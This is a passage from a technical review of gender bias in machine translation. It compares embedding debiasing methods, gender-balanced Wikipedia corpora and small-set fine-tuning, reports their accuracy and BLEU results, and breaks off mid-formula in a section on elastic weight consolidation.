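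A real decoder is more complicated than this sum, but pronouns do seem to have little influence in some systems. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) reports that the translation model OPUS-MT used the gender cue in a sentence to choose the right form 6% of the time, compared with 30% for NLLB-200 and 38% for mBART.

### Training on debiased static vectors

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019), in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, trained English–Spanish Transformers on 16.6 million sentence pairs. They initialized the layer-0 table, which a Transformer normally learns during training, with static vectors from ordinary GloVe, GloVe after Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection, or GN-GloVe. They tried each version in the encoder, the decoder and both.

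Their test sentences follow the pattern "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as a …", with "him", "Mary" or "John" in place of "her" and many different occupations. Spanish has to choose between "amiga" (female friend) and "amigo" (male friend). These are the results with the vectors in both encoder and decoder:

| Starting vectors | BLEU | "Amiga" after "her" | "Amiga" after "Mary" |
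|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.78 | 99.8% | 69.5% |
| GloVe | 30.62 | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| GloVe after projection | 29.95 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GN-GloVe | 30.74 | 99.6% | 56.4% |

The ordinary system was already almost perfect with "her", so debiasing had almost nothing to improve. The 30-point gain is for "Mary", and about 20 of those points came from ordinary GloVe vectors without debiasing. Better starting vectors may simply have helped the system learn that Mary is a woman's name.

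Other settings gave erratic results. The system wrote "amiga" after "her" 2.6% of the time with ordinary GloVe in the encoder only, and 12.0% of the time with projected GloVe in the decoder only. Both versions had normal BLEU scores. The test sentences are nearly identical, so a system that always uses the same word for "friend" gets almost all of them right or almost all wrong. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of this is chance. Their sample translations also conflict with their percentages. The system with projected vectors in the encoder reportedly scored 100% after "her", but one of its samples calls a female refrigeration mechanic "amigo".

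The percentages also don't measure whether the job title has the correct gender. In the samples, most systems wrote "mi amiga trabaja como mecánico", with a masculine job title for a woman. Only the system with GN-GloVe on both sides wrote "mecánica", although it had a poor score for "Mary". Training kept updating the vectors, so it could bring back a stereotype that debiasing had removed at the start.

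Le, Hansal and Sadat tried the same approach with much less data in *An Empirical Study on Gender Bias within an Indigenous Language Revitalization Perspective*. They used 1.3 million sentence pairs in English and Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada that has no grammatical gender and can express a whole English sentence in one long word. Starting from debiased vectors lowered BLEU from 35.00 to 32.76 for translation into English but raised it from 16.5 to 18.34 for translation into Inuktitut. A system that also used information about which words correspond to each other reached 36.61 and 20.5, though this information alone gave 35.93 and 19.30.

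Le and colleagues suspect that the pre-trained vectors covered too few words. They did not train a system on ordinary pre-trained vectors for comparison, so it is unclear whether debiasing caused either change. For English pronouns, precision rose from 13.9% to 22.2% for "she" but fell from 16.1% to 11.3% for "her". These percentages fit totals of 36 and 62 words, which would mean three more correct cases of "she" and three fewer of "her". Inuktitut sentences often contain no cue to a person's gender, and weakening the stereotype cannot help the system choose correctly without one.

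### Editing a trained system

In *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, Iluz, Elazar and colleagues (2024) avoided training a new model by editing OPUS-MT, an existing open-source translation model with six encoder layers and six decoder layers. They tested it on translation from English into German, Hebrew and Russian.

They edited tables of fixed vectors and left the layers that compute contextual vectors unchanged. The encoder's input table has a vector for each English token. The decoder has an input table for the tokens it has already generated and an output table for scoring possible next tokens. They tried three methods on each table: Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection, which they call hard debiasing; INLP, which removes one direction after another; and LEACE, which makes the smallest change that stops linear classifiers from detecting gender.

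They also varied which tokens to edit: the whole vocabulary, all tokens in occupation words, or only occupation words that are a single token.

The test used the 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences in WinoMT, about people such as female lawyers and male nurses. Without any edit, average accuracy across the three languages was 48.1%. These are the averages after each edit, in percent:

| Method | Encoder's input table edited | Decoder's input table edited | Decoder's output table edited |
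|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | 49.6 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| INLP | 43.2 | 50.0 | 50.7 |
| LEACE | 43.4 | 53.8 | 53.8 |

LEACE in the decoder gives the best result, a gain of 5.7 points, or about 90 more correct sentences per language. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from following the pronoun better. A system that makes everyone male would get about half of these sentences right, so an edit that only made the system ignore the stereotype could raise accuracy from 48% to about 50%. Iluz and colleagues give no separate results for women and men, and none for stereotypical sentences, where weakening the stereotype could lower accuracy.

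The argument for debiasing applies most directly to the encoder, which processes the English word "doctor", but surprisingly, INLP and LEACE lowered accuracy by almost five points when applied there. This may be because the later layers had learned to work with the original vectors and could not adapt. Similarly, Dev and colleagues found that projecting out gender in BERT only at test time made its inferences more biased.

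Another explanation, from Iluz and colleagues, is that INLP and LEACE are linear methods and so should work best at the end of the decoder, after all the nonlinear layers, whereas hard debiasing has a nonlinear component. This does not fit their own results well, because LEACE did equally well at the decoder's input, before any of its layers. Subtracting a fixed direction, the main step in hard debiasing, is also linear.

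It is also unclear why debiasing the decoder's embeddings helps, since they include German words such as "Arzt" and "Ärztin", in which gender is part of the meaning.

Hard debiasing and LEACE lowered BLEU only slightly. INLP improved gender accuracy but lowered BLEU more, probably because it removes more information that the system needs for translation.

Iluz and colleagues also checked some of the Hebrew translations by hand, for hard debiasing of single-token occupations in the encoder. The edit changed 184 of the 1,584 translations. Of these, 32% went from the wrong gender to the right one, 3% went from right to wrong, and 65% kept the same gender for the tested person. The net gain was roughly 53 sentences, or 3.4% of the test. In some of the translations where the tested person's gender stayed the same, the edit changed the gender of the other person in the sentence. For example, an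 auditor of unknown gender was translated as a woman instead of a man, which is equally acceptable. The hand check supports the automatic score, but it does not cover LEACE, the method with the largest gain.

### Whole words and fragments

Editing every token garbled the translations, so Iluz and colleagues left this option out of their gender results. The edit in the real system did more than erase the cue in the pronoun, which was its only effect in the argument at the start. It also damaged the rest of the sentence by changing the vectors of words that have nothing to do with gender.

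Editing only single-token occupations worked best, but the benefit depended on the language:

| Target language | Occupations that are a single token | No edit | All occupation tokens edited | Only single-token occupations edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83% | 57.7 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Hebrew | 65% | 45.6 | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Russian | 59% | 41.0 | 41.0 | 41.2 |

The accuracies after editing are the best results from hard debiasing and INLP across the three tables, so they are somewhat flattering.

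An occupation that is a single token has a vector that represents only that word, but if the occupation is split into fragments, editing a fragment's vector affects every word that contains it. Editing the "-in" of a split "Ärztin", for example, would also change other feminine job titles with that ending. The gender direction also comes from whole words such as "she" and "he", so it may not describe fragments well.

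Iluz and colleagues suggest that Russian benefited least because its nouns have more case forms. Each form is rarer than the word as a whole, so the tokenizer is more likely to split it. The pattern is plausible, but three languages are too few to establish it. Hebrew has only slightly more single-token occupations than Russian, yet it gained 2.8 points and Russian 0.2. The difference between the two ways of editing occupations is also tiny in Hebrew and Russian. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, since the paper reports the German gain as 3.7 points in its text and 4.2 in its table.

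### Keeping factual gender

The ideal edit would remove the gender stereotype from "doctor" without weakening the gender information that "her" provides. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) tries to do this in ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned for translation. Using a larger model does not solve the problem by itself, since *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that decoder-only language models do not generally beat encoder–decoder systems on gender accuracy.

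The method uses two sets of translation prompts. The first contains short sentences about 219 occupations, such as "The X is there", where a German translation has to begin with "Der" or "Die". These prompts reveal the stereotype. The second replaces the occupations with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen", which reveal factual gender. LEACE then identifies the dimensions that correlate with the stereotype. The method deletes most of them but keeps those that are much more closely related to factual gender. A threshold controls how many it keeps. The method builds these changes into the weights of 11 layers, so the model needs no extra step when it translates.

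Information about factual gender overlaps with information about gender stereotypes. In Llama 2, a related model, factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions, while the stereotype was spread weakly over hundreds. With a strict threshold, the edit removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 54–69% of that with factual gender.

The results below use WinoMT's ΔS (the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases) and ΔG (the gap between masculine and feminine cases), both ideally zero. COMET scores translation quality using a neural model trained on human judgments.

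| Edit to ALMA-R | German ΔS | German ΔG | German COMET | Czech ΔS | Czech ΔG | Czech COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 3.7 | 86.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 | 89.7 |
| Erase stereotype | 20.5 | 10.0 | 85.3 | 21.6 | 17.7 | 88.6 |
| Keep a little factual gender | 22.6 | 3.3 | 85.1 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 88.5 |
| Keep more factual gender | 22.1 | −10.1 | 85.4 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 88.8 |

Erasing the stereotype without protecting factual gender reduced ΔS but increased ΔG, especially in Czech. The model relied less on stereotypes but did worse on women relative to men. It may have also lost some of the information in the pronoun and fallen back on masculine forms. The single accuracy figure that Iluz and colleagues report could hide an effect like this.

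Keeping more factual gender reduced the problem in Czech without removing it. In German, the lower threshold kept ΔG near zero, while the higher one put feminine cases ten points ahead of masculine ones. The right threshold therefore depends on the language. The paper also gives two different values for the German ΔS, 22.6 in one table and 14.4 in another, for what appears to be the same setting.

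On BUG, a test with naturally occurring sentences, the original model had a German ΔS of only 7.8 but a ΔG of 32.5. The edits left ΔG between 27.8 and 33.6. So in ordinary text, the main problem may be a general preference for masculine forms that hardly changes when the edits weaken stereotypes about occupations.

### Do intrinsic measures predict translations?

How thoroughly a debiasing method removes gender from the vectors is a poor guide to how it will affect translation. INLP and LEACE are meant to hide gender from linear classifiers wherever they are applied, but in experiments by Iluz and colleagues, they made translations worse when applied in the encoder and better when applied in the decoder. Hard debiasing leaves much more of the stereotype in the vectors, as Gonen and Goldberg showed, but it was the only method that helped in the encoder.

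The wider evidence is mixed. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found little relation between WEAT scores and application bias, but they tested only classification tasks, not translation. In pronoun resolution, they found a positive correlation between the two when they used word2vec, which has one vector per word, but no significant correlation when they used fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments. They suspected that fragments make debiasing less predictable, because changing one word also affects others that share its letters.

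However, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* found correlations of 0.83–0.91 for both kinds of vectors when both tests used the same words, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for WEAT's standard word lists. The choice of words seems to matter more than the fragments, at least in that task.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared 19 contextual models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* and found that intrinsic and extrinsic metrics do not necessarily agree, even after correcting for mismatches between them. None of the 19 models had been debiased, so the study is more informative about choosing between models than about the effect of debiasing one.

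Intrinsic tests are also harder to design when the target language has grammatical gender. Words with the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, and in Spanish most words for both science and art topics are feminine, such as "ciencia" (science) and "escultura" (sculpture). A literal Spanish translation of WEAT therefore partly measures grammar. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms, but still found no positive correlation between WEAT scores and gender bias in Spanish hate speech detection.

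An intrinsic test can show whether debiasing removed the intended information from the vectors, but measuring its effect on translation requires evaluating the translations themselves, with separate scores for women and men.

### The gain and the price

Editing a trained system requires no gender-balanced parallel corpus. For each target language, Iluz and colleagues needed one native speaker to translate or adapt ten pairs of gendered words, and used a list of occupations that three native speakers had translated. Limisiewicz and colleagues needed prompt templates, the occupation list and the 13 pairs of factually gendered words. Neither method retrains the translation model, whereas Escudé Font and Costa-jussà needed three to five days on four graphics cards to train each system.

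Testing uses up some of the effort that debiasing the embeddings saves. Three methods, three embedding tables and three choices of tokens make 27 combinations per language, and the wrong one can lower accuracy or ruin the translation. WinoMT makes these tests quick, but choosing the best of many combinations and measuring its gain on the same sentences exaggerates the gain.

Debiasing the embeddings takes little work, so a gain of a few points of accuracy may be worthwhile for a language without balanced data. But the gain is small for a system whose users need to rely on the gender in its translations. Even with LEACE in the decoder, OPUS-MT failed on about 730 of the 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences.

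## Why is gender-balanced parallel text scarce, and what does collecting it achieve?

A translation system learns its stereotypes from its training data, so another way to reduce them is to train it on sentence pairs that mention women as often as men. Such pairs are hard to find, and equal numbers alone do not remove the stereotypes.

### Two kinds of balance

A corpus is balanced overall when it mentions women as often as men. It is balanced within occupations when it also has as many female as male engineers, as many male as female nurses, and so on. Suppose a corpus has 200 sentences:

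| Occupation | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90 | 10 |
| Engineer | 10 | 90 |

Women and men appear in 100 sentences each, so this corpus is balanced overall. But a system that ignores pronouns and guesses gender from the occupation gets 180 of the 200 sentences right, so training on the corpus does little to discourage stereotyped guesses.

Balancing gender within every occupation also balances it overall, but it takes far more text. Doing this here by deleting sentences would leave only ten from each group, or 40 of the 200.

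### The imbalance in real corpora

Saunders and Byrne counted the sentences with words such as "he", "she", "man" and "woman" on the English side of their three training corpora:

| Languages | Sentence pairs | Gendered pairs | Masculine per feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 17.5 million | 2.1 million | 2.4 |
| English–Spanish | 10 million | 1.1 million | 1.1 |
| English–Hebrew | 185,000 | 21,400 | 1.8 |

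Assuming few sentences contain words of both genders, the English–German corpus has roughly 620,000 feminine sentences and 1.5 million masculine ones. Deleting the surplus masculine sentences would balance the corpus overall and remove only about 5% of it. The English–Hebrew corpus, which comes from TED talks, has only about 7,600 feminine sentences to cover every occupation.

The English–Spanish corpus consists of United Nations documents and looks almost gender-balanced. Saunders and Byrne found that this apparent balance comes largely from phrases such as "violence against women" and "empower women", which don't mention an occupation. On WinoMT, which has equal numbers of women and men, the system they trained on this corpus produced more than six masculine translations for every feminine one.

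Counting English words also understates the imbalance for a system that translates into Spanish, where many words that are neutral in English must be masculine or feminine. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) compares both sides of four English–Spanish corpora, using two random samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each. For English, it counts how often 18 gendered words appear. For Spanish, it uses the language model GPT-4 Turbo to list every noun and pronoun that refers to a person, along with its grammatical gender.

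| Corpus | Masculine per feminine, English | Masculine per feminine, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Europarl (European Parliament debates) | 1.4–1.5 | 3.9–4.0 |
| CCAligned (web pages) | 1.1 | 4.0–4.5 |
| Global Voices (news and stories) | 1.4 | 4.4–4.5 |
| WMT-News (news) | 3.1–3.4 | 5.2–6.0 |

The two columns come from different methods, so they are only roughly comparable. The English ratio for CCAligned is based on about 30 words per sample. In Spanish, "doctores" counts as masculine even when the group includes women. This still matters for translation, because training on "doctores" for every mixed group gives a system more examples of the masculine form. The Spanish side also contains far more gendered words. In one Europarl sample, Derner and colleagues counted 677, compared with 55 in English.

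Collecting more text does not necessarily improve gender balance. In *Evaluating Machine Translation Datasets for Low-Web Data Languages*, Nigatu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) examined translation data for Afan Oromo, Amharic and Tigrinya, three languages with little text online. They found a large skew towards men in people's names and in the grammatical gender of verbs. Harmful depictions of women were most prominent for the language with the most data.

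### Swapping gender in a sentence pair

In English, "The new teacher said he was tired" becomes a sentence about a woman when "he" changes to "she". In the Spanish translation, four words have to change:

- El nuevo profesor dijo que estaba cansado.
- La nueva profesora dijo que estaba cansada.

Spanish normally leaves out the subject pronoun, as it does here, so a program can't find the words to change by looking for a translation of "he". It has to determine that "nuevo" and "cansado" both describe the teacher. That is harder when a sentence mentions two people, as in "El profesor llamó al médico porque estaba cansado" (The teacher called the doctor because he was tired). If only the teacher is to become a woman, the program must determine who was tired to know whether to change "cansado".

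Algorithms for swapping gender in such languages exist, but Saunders and Byrne considered a reliable method for whole sentence pairs beyond the scope of their work. Instead, they swapped the gendered words in the English sentences and machine-translated the results.

People can do the swapping by hand, but it is slow. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, made masculine and feminine versions of sentences from FLORES+, a test collection that exists in about 200 languages. Of 1,012 sentences, 363 referred to people by gender in the Spanish version and 155 in the English version. About a quarter of the 363 gave the gender of several people, and in these Murillo and colleagues mainly changed the gender of the most important one. They also had to replace names, for example "Cristina" with "Cristian". For well-known people such as the racing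 driver Fernando Alonso, they used a plausible alternative where the context allowed.

### Extracting sentences from Wikipedia

Another option is to look for real sentences about women that already have translations. Costa-jussà, Li Lin and España-Bonet (2019), in *GeBioToolkit*, built a program that extracts them from Wikipedia biographies. It works in four steps:

1. Take a list of living people with a Wikipedia article and follow the links to the same person's article in other languages.
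2. Convert every sentence into a vector using LASER, a model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, whatever their language. Pair up the sentences that match best.
3. Count the gendered pronouns in each article to determine the person's gender, then delete sentences about men until there are as many about women.
4. Delete pairs in which one sentence is at least 20% longer than the other, since the longer one probably contains extra information.

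To match sentences, the program divides the cosine similarity of two sentences x and y by the average similarity of each to its k nearest neighbours in the other language:

margin(x, y) = cos(x, y) / [½ (mean cos of x with its neighbours + mean cos of y with its neighbours)]

If x and y have a cosine of 0.8 and their neighbours average 0.5, the margin is 1.6, so they are probably translations of each other. If the neighbours also average 0.8, the margin is only 1. This can happen with a stock sentence like "He was born in London", which resembles hundreds of others.

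Gender-balanced parallel text is scarce mainly because only 13–23% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, depending on the language and the year of the count. Requiring each biography to exist in several languages shrinks the supply further. When Costa-jussà and colleagues looked for living people with articles in each of 11 large languages, they found 13,676 men and 3,609 women.

For English, Spanish and Catalan together, the program found 53,389 sentences from men's biographies and 28,016 from women's. Balancing them meant discarding 47.5% of the men's sentences. The length filter then unbalanced the corpus again, leaving 16,679 sentences about men and 10,730 about women. The researchers released 16,000 unedited sentences and 2,000 corrected by fluent speakers, with half of each set about women. Seven speakers checked 50 of the unedited examples and judged that all three versions had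 the same meaning in 87.5% of cases on average.

The program also assigns gender to biographies rather than to sentences. One English sentence in the corpus begins "His poetry is characterized by a colloquial language". The Spanish version begins "Su poesía", where "su" can mean "his" or "her", and nothing else in the Spanish sentence indicates the poet's gender. This pair counts towards the men's half, but it contains no masculine Spanish form for a person that a system could learn from. A corpus with equal numbers of sentences from men's and women's biographies can therefore have unequal numbers of masculine and feminine forms.

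### Fine-tuning on the biographies

In *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020) used the same program for only English and Spanish. The program found about 27,000 sentences about women and 47,000 about men, and they cut the total to 54,000.

They first trained a Transformer on two million sentence pairs from Europarl. They then fine-tuned it on the biographies alone, on the biographies with 5–40% of Europarl, or on both corpora in full. Including the original data is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting. As a control, they trained another system from scratch on both corpora. These are the results for English to Spanish, with gender accuracy on WinoMT in percent:

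| Training | BLEU | All sentences | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl | 26.9 | 46.6 | 53.5 | 44.3 |
| Both corpora, from scratch | 28.4 | 47.3 | 56.2 | 39.0 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies | 27.5 | 48.3 | 59.3 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies and 40% of Europarl | 28.6 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuned on both corpora in full | 28.7 | 49.8 | 66.3 | 44.5 |

Fine-tuning on both corpora in full raised overall accuracy by 3.2 points, to 49.8%. This is still low, since a system that translated everyone as male would score 47%. Accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences hardly changed and never exceeded 45.0%.

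Almost all of the improvement was in stereotypical sentences. The best system got about 200 more of these 1,584 sentences right, but only about 125 more across the whole test, so accuracy must have fallen on sentences that are neither stereotypical nor anti-stereotypical. The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical accuracy, ΔS, widened from 9.2 to 21.8 points.

The original system used masculine forms for most people. Fine-tuning made it use feminine forms more often, but mainly for occupations that it already associated with women. The feminine F1 score rose from 35.9 to 62.0 in stereotypical sentences but fell from 28.2 to 26.3 in anti-stereotypical ones.

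One would expect this from a corpus that is balanced overall but not within occupations. When Costa-jussà and colleagues sorted the 2,000 corrected sentences by topic, they found the largest differences between women and men in sport, religion, and a category that includes law enforcement and the armed forces. Costa-jussà and de Jorge also trained word2vec vectors on the 54,000 sentences alone. Clustering the vectors of stereotyped words still separated "masculine" from "feminine" ones with 68.5% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for vectors from Europarl. The two figures cover different words, so they aren't directly comparable, but 68.5% is well above the 50% expected by chance. Costa-jussà and de Jorge name an equal distribution of professions as the next step.

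A second likely reason is that biographies are mostly about one person. WinoMT requires the system to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, and it cannot practise this on a sentence such as "She was also recognised in 2015". Later work on English–Spanish supports this explanation. *Linguistic Knowledge-Infused Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2026) describes training two language models to identify the gendered people and the grammatical cues in a sentence before translating it. This raised gender accuracy by 15 points and reduced the gap between the genders by 27 on *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022), a test with realistic sentences in matching masculine and feminine versions. The models and the test differ from those of 2020, so the sizes of the gains cannot be compared.

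The improvement in BLEU has little to do with gender. The best fine-tuned system gained 1.9 points over the original, but training from scratch on both corpora gained 1.5. Europarl contains only parliamentary debates, and the BLEU test consists of news, so adding encyclopedia text probably helped by covering more topics.

It is also unclear how much of the gain in gender accuracy comes from balance. Costa-jussà and de Jorge did not fine-tune a system on an unbalanced set of biographies for comparison, and they used stronger dropout during fine-tuning than in the original training.

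### Balancing each occupation

*OCCGEN* (Costa-jussà, Basta and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that balances the data within occupations. The program gets each person's gender and occupation from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, and matches sentences much as GeBioToolkit does. For each occupation, it then keeps the same number of women and men and the same number of sentences about each. For example, if the data contain four female doctors with five sentences and seven male doctors with ten, it keeps at most four doctors and five sentences for each gender. It drops any occupation in which only one gender appears.

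Very little text is left at the end:

| Languages | Stage | People | Occupations | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic | Before alignment | 14,635 | 256 | – |
| | Aligned | 2,436 | 203 | 6,732 |
| | Balanced | 286 | 59 | 524 |
| English, Swahili | Before alignment | 1,371 | 281 | – |
| | Aligned | 1,053 | 73 | 5,426 |
| | Balanced | 277 | 38 | 730 |

Balancing removed 92% of the aligned sentences in the first group and 87% in the second. Some of the remaining occupations, such as monarch, are not very useful for learning to translate ordinary job titles. The researchers also extracted training data for English with Spanish, Russian and Arabic, but left it unbalanced to keep as much of it as possible. They suggest balancing it later artificially, for example by repeating sentences or swapping gender.

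The small balanced set is still useful as a test. Annotators checked whether existing systems translated one marked word for a person, such as "weightlifter", with the correct gender. From English into Arabic, the systems chose the correct gender for 41% of the words about women and 78% of those about men. The figures were 62% and 71% for Spanish, and 68% and 81% for Russian. The sentences come from real biographies, so the disadvantage for women also occurs outside artificial sentences like those in WinoMT.

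### The four costs

Reducing gender bias in translation can require data collection and computing time, make translations worse, and fail to cover some cases. With balanced biographies, the main drawbacks are the need to collect data and the cases they don't cover.

Automatic extraction needs no translators, but its yield depends on the size of Wikipedia in both languages. In 2019, the English edition had 922,120 biographies of living people, the Spanish 148,445 and the Catalan 40,983. A language with a few hundred such articles would yield almost nothing after balancing. Extracted pairs also contain alignment errors, and correcting them requires fluent speakers.

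The amount of computation depends on how much of the original corpus the fine-tuning includes. One pass through the 54,000 biography sentences processes less than 3% as many sentence pairs as one pass through Europarl. But the highest gender accuracy required training on all of Europarl again. Costa-jussà and de Jorge do not report training times.

Translation quality, as measured by BLEU, rose in every setting, partly because the original corpus was narrow. A system trained on more varied text would gain less from Wikipedia.

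The main limitation of gender-balanced text is the cases it leaves uncovered. Translation improved little for female doctors and male nurses, the people for whom stereotypes cause errors. Wikipedia also has many biographies of politicians and athletes but few of cleaners, so balancing its sentences cannot provide examples for every occupation. Both sets of biographies include only women and men. The occupation-balancing program can handle other genders, but Wikidata listed very few people of other genders.

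### Resources from 2025 and 2026

Recent balanced resources are mostly written or adapted by people, and they are small.

| Dataset | Languages | Size | What is balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGeNTE (2025) | English into German, Greek, Italian and Spanish | 1,500 pairs per language | Neutral and gendered translations |
| FairTranslate (2025) | English–French | 2,418 pairs | Male, female and inclusive versions |
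| FLORES+Gender (2026) | Spanish into Basque | 363 sentences, each in two versions | Masculine and feminine versions |
| | English into Basque | 155 sentences, each in two versions | Masculine and feminine versions |

*FairTranslate* (2025) comes closest to balance within occupations. Each sentence is about a person with a particular occupation and appears in three versions, in which the person is a woman, a man or neither, so the 2,418 pairs amount to about 806 different sentences. It is also one of the few resources with French translations that refer to people who are neither women nor men.

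mGeNTE, described in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), is balanced in a different sense. Half of its sentences leave a person's gender open and call for a neutral translation, which professional translators wrote. The other half state the gender. The sentences come from Europarl, and FBK, the Italian research institute that distributes the dataset, does not describe this half as balanced between women and men.

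Murillo and colleagues adapted the FLORES+Gender set by hand. It can be used to test whether translations are worse when the original is about a woman, but because Basque has no grammatical gender, the set contains no examples of choosing between masculine and feminine job titles.

*Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023) provides a similar resource for translation into English. It has 1,250–1,850 examples each for Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, with feminine, masculine and neutral English versions. The examples help with choosing between "he" and "she", but not with gendered job titles in German or Spanish.

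Researchers designed these datasets mainly for testing. Anyone who fine-tunes a system on one of them needs a different test afterwards, because the system will have been trained on the answers.

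## What does it cost to fine-tune a translation model on a few hundred balanced sentences?

Fine-tuning on the 54,000 Wikipedia sentences raised gender accuracy by about three points. Saunders and Byrne gained 18 points in German with 388 sentences they wrote themselves. Such a set is easy to produce, and training on it takes minutes. But the training makes the system worse at translating everything else, and much of their work deals with limiting that damage.

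### The 388 sentences

All the sentences follow the template "The [profession] finished [his/her] work". Saunders and Byrne filled it with 194 occupations from a list based on US labour statistics, once with "his" and once with "her". They merged specialised titles, so industrial engineers and locomotive engineers both became "engineer". A machine translated the sentences first, and people then checked the results. In German, a pair looks like this:

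- The trainer finished his work: Der Trainer beendete seine Arbeit.
- The trainer finished her work: Die Trainerin beendete ihre Arbeit.

Unlike the Wikipedia biographies, this set is balanced within every occupation, so the system has to use the pronoun.

Saunders and Byrne treat the task as domain adaptation, which means training a general system further on a small amount of one kind of text, such as medical articles, so that it translates that kind better. Here the "domain" is text without gender bias. Saunders (2021), in *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, gives two reasons not to retrain from scratch: it usually takes days, and the full training data may reinforce the bias.

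A higher WinoMT score could mean only that the system has learned the feminine forms of the job titles in the test. To check this, Saunders and Byrne made a control set without any occupation that appears in WinoMT. This left 216 sentences, and they added sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work" to bring the total back to 388.

### Gains and losses

These are the results for English to German:

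| System | WinoMT accuracy | Gain | BLEU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | – | 42.7 | – |
| Control set | 71.2% | 11.1 | 40.6 | 2.1 |
| Full set, stopped early | 78.3% | 18.2 | 40.8 | 1.9 |
| Full set, trained to convergence | 85.3% | 25.2 | 36.5 | 6.2 |
| Full set, elastic weight consolidation | 74.2% | 14.1 | 42.2 | 0.5 |
| Original output, rescored by the converged system | 81.7% | 21.6 | 42.5 | 0.2 |

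"Stopped early" means training ended when BLEU on a separate validation set had fallen by 5%. Training to convergence continued until the system had more or less learned the 388 sentences. BLEU fell by 1.9 for the first 18 points of accuracy gained, and by another 4.3 for the next seven.

With early stopping, the German system's ΔS, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases, fell from 13.4 to 6.5, and its ratio of masculine to feminine translations fell from 3.4 to 1.3. These changes go beyond the main effect of the biographies, which was to produce more feminine forms for jobs the system already associated with women.

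Fine-tuning on the control set kept 11 of the 18 points, so most of the gain does not depend on having seen the tested job titles. The true share of the gain that doesn't depend on them may be higher, because the control set also has fewer occupations (108 instead of 194).

The results for Spanish and Hebrew are similar, except for rescoring:

| System | Spanish accuracy | Spanish BLEU | Hebrew accuracy | Hebrew BLEU |
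|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.6% | 27.8 | 51.3% | 23.8 |
| Control set | 64.1% | 26.5 | 56.5% | 23.1 |
| Full set, stopped early | 68.6% | 26.7 | 65.7% | 22.9 |
| Full set, converged | 72.4% | 25.3 | 72.6% | 22.5 |
| Full set, elastic weight consolidation | 67.8% | 27.2 | 65.2% | 23.3 |
| Original output, rescored | 68.4% | 27.7 | 63.8% | 23.6 |

In Hebrew, the control set gained only 5 points, compared with 14 for the full set. The Hebrew system was trained on just 185,000 sentence pairs, which probably contained too few feminine job titles for it to learn them without the full set. The system also kept most of its stereotypes, with ΔS falling only from 26.4 to 20.2.

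In Spanish, ΔS went from 2.0 to −8.7, so the system became better at translating female doctors and male nurses than male doctors and female nurses. ΔS was close to zero at first only because the original system translated nearly everyone as male.

### Catastrophic forgetting

BLEU falls because of catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, explain that a network uses the same weights for old and new tasks, so training on a new task can change weights that the old task depends on. The fine-tuning loss covers only the 388 sentences, so it doesn't penalize the system for getting worse at translating news.

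Saunders writes that this can happen in translation when the model shrinks the parameters for words from its earlier training text, which makes those words less probable. A related problem is overfitting, where a model does very well on the fine-tuning sentences but poorly on slight variations of them. This fine-tuning set is small and repetitive, and overfitting is common with either.

*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on some language pairs made models forget others once the data reached about 120,000 sentence pairs. Forgetting was severe at 1.2 million pairs, and larger models forgot less. Saunders and Byrne used only 388 sentences, yet found that this lowered BLEU much faster than fine-tuning on a large part of the original training data. Their sentences all have nearly the same length and structure, so a system trained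 on them for long enough becomes poorly suited to ordinary text.

Fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities that BLEU does not measure. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) reports that general methods for preventing forgetting do not preserve a large language model's ability to follow translation-specific instructions.

The simplest remedy is to stop training sooner, but this also gives up some of the gain. Another is to mix in ordinary training sentences. Saunders and Byrne tried two others, changing the training loss and changing how the system produces translations.

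### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, is a method from Kirkpatrick and colleagues that makes it costly to change the weights that matter most for the old task. If L(θ) is the ordinary loss on the 388 sentences for a model with weights θ, the new loss is

L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ Σ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

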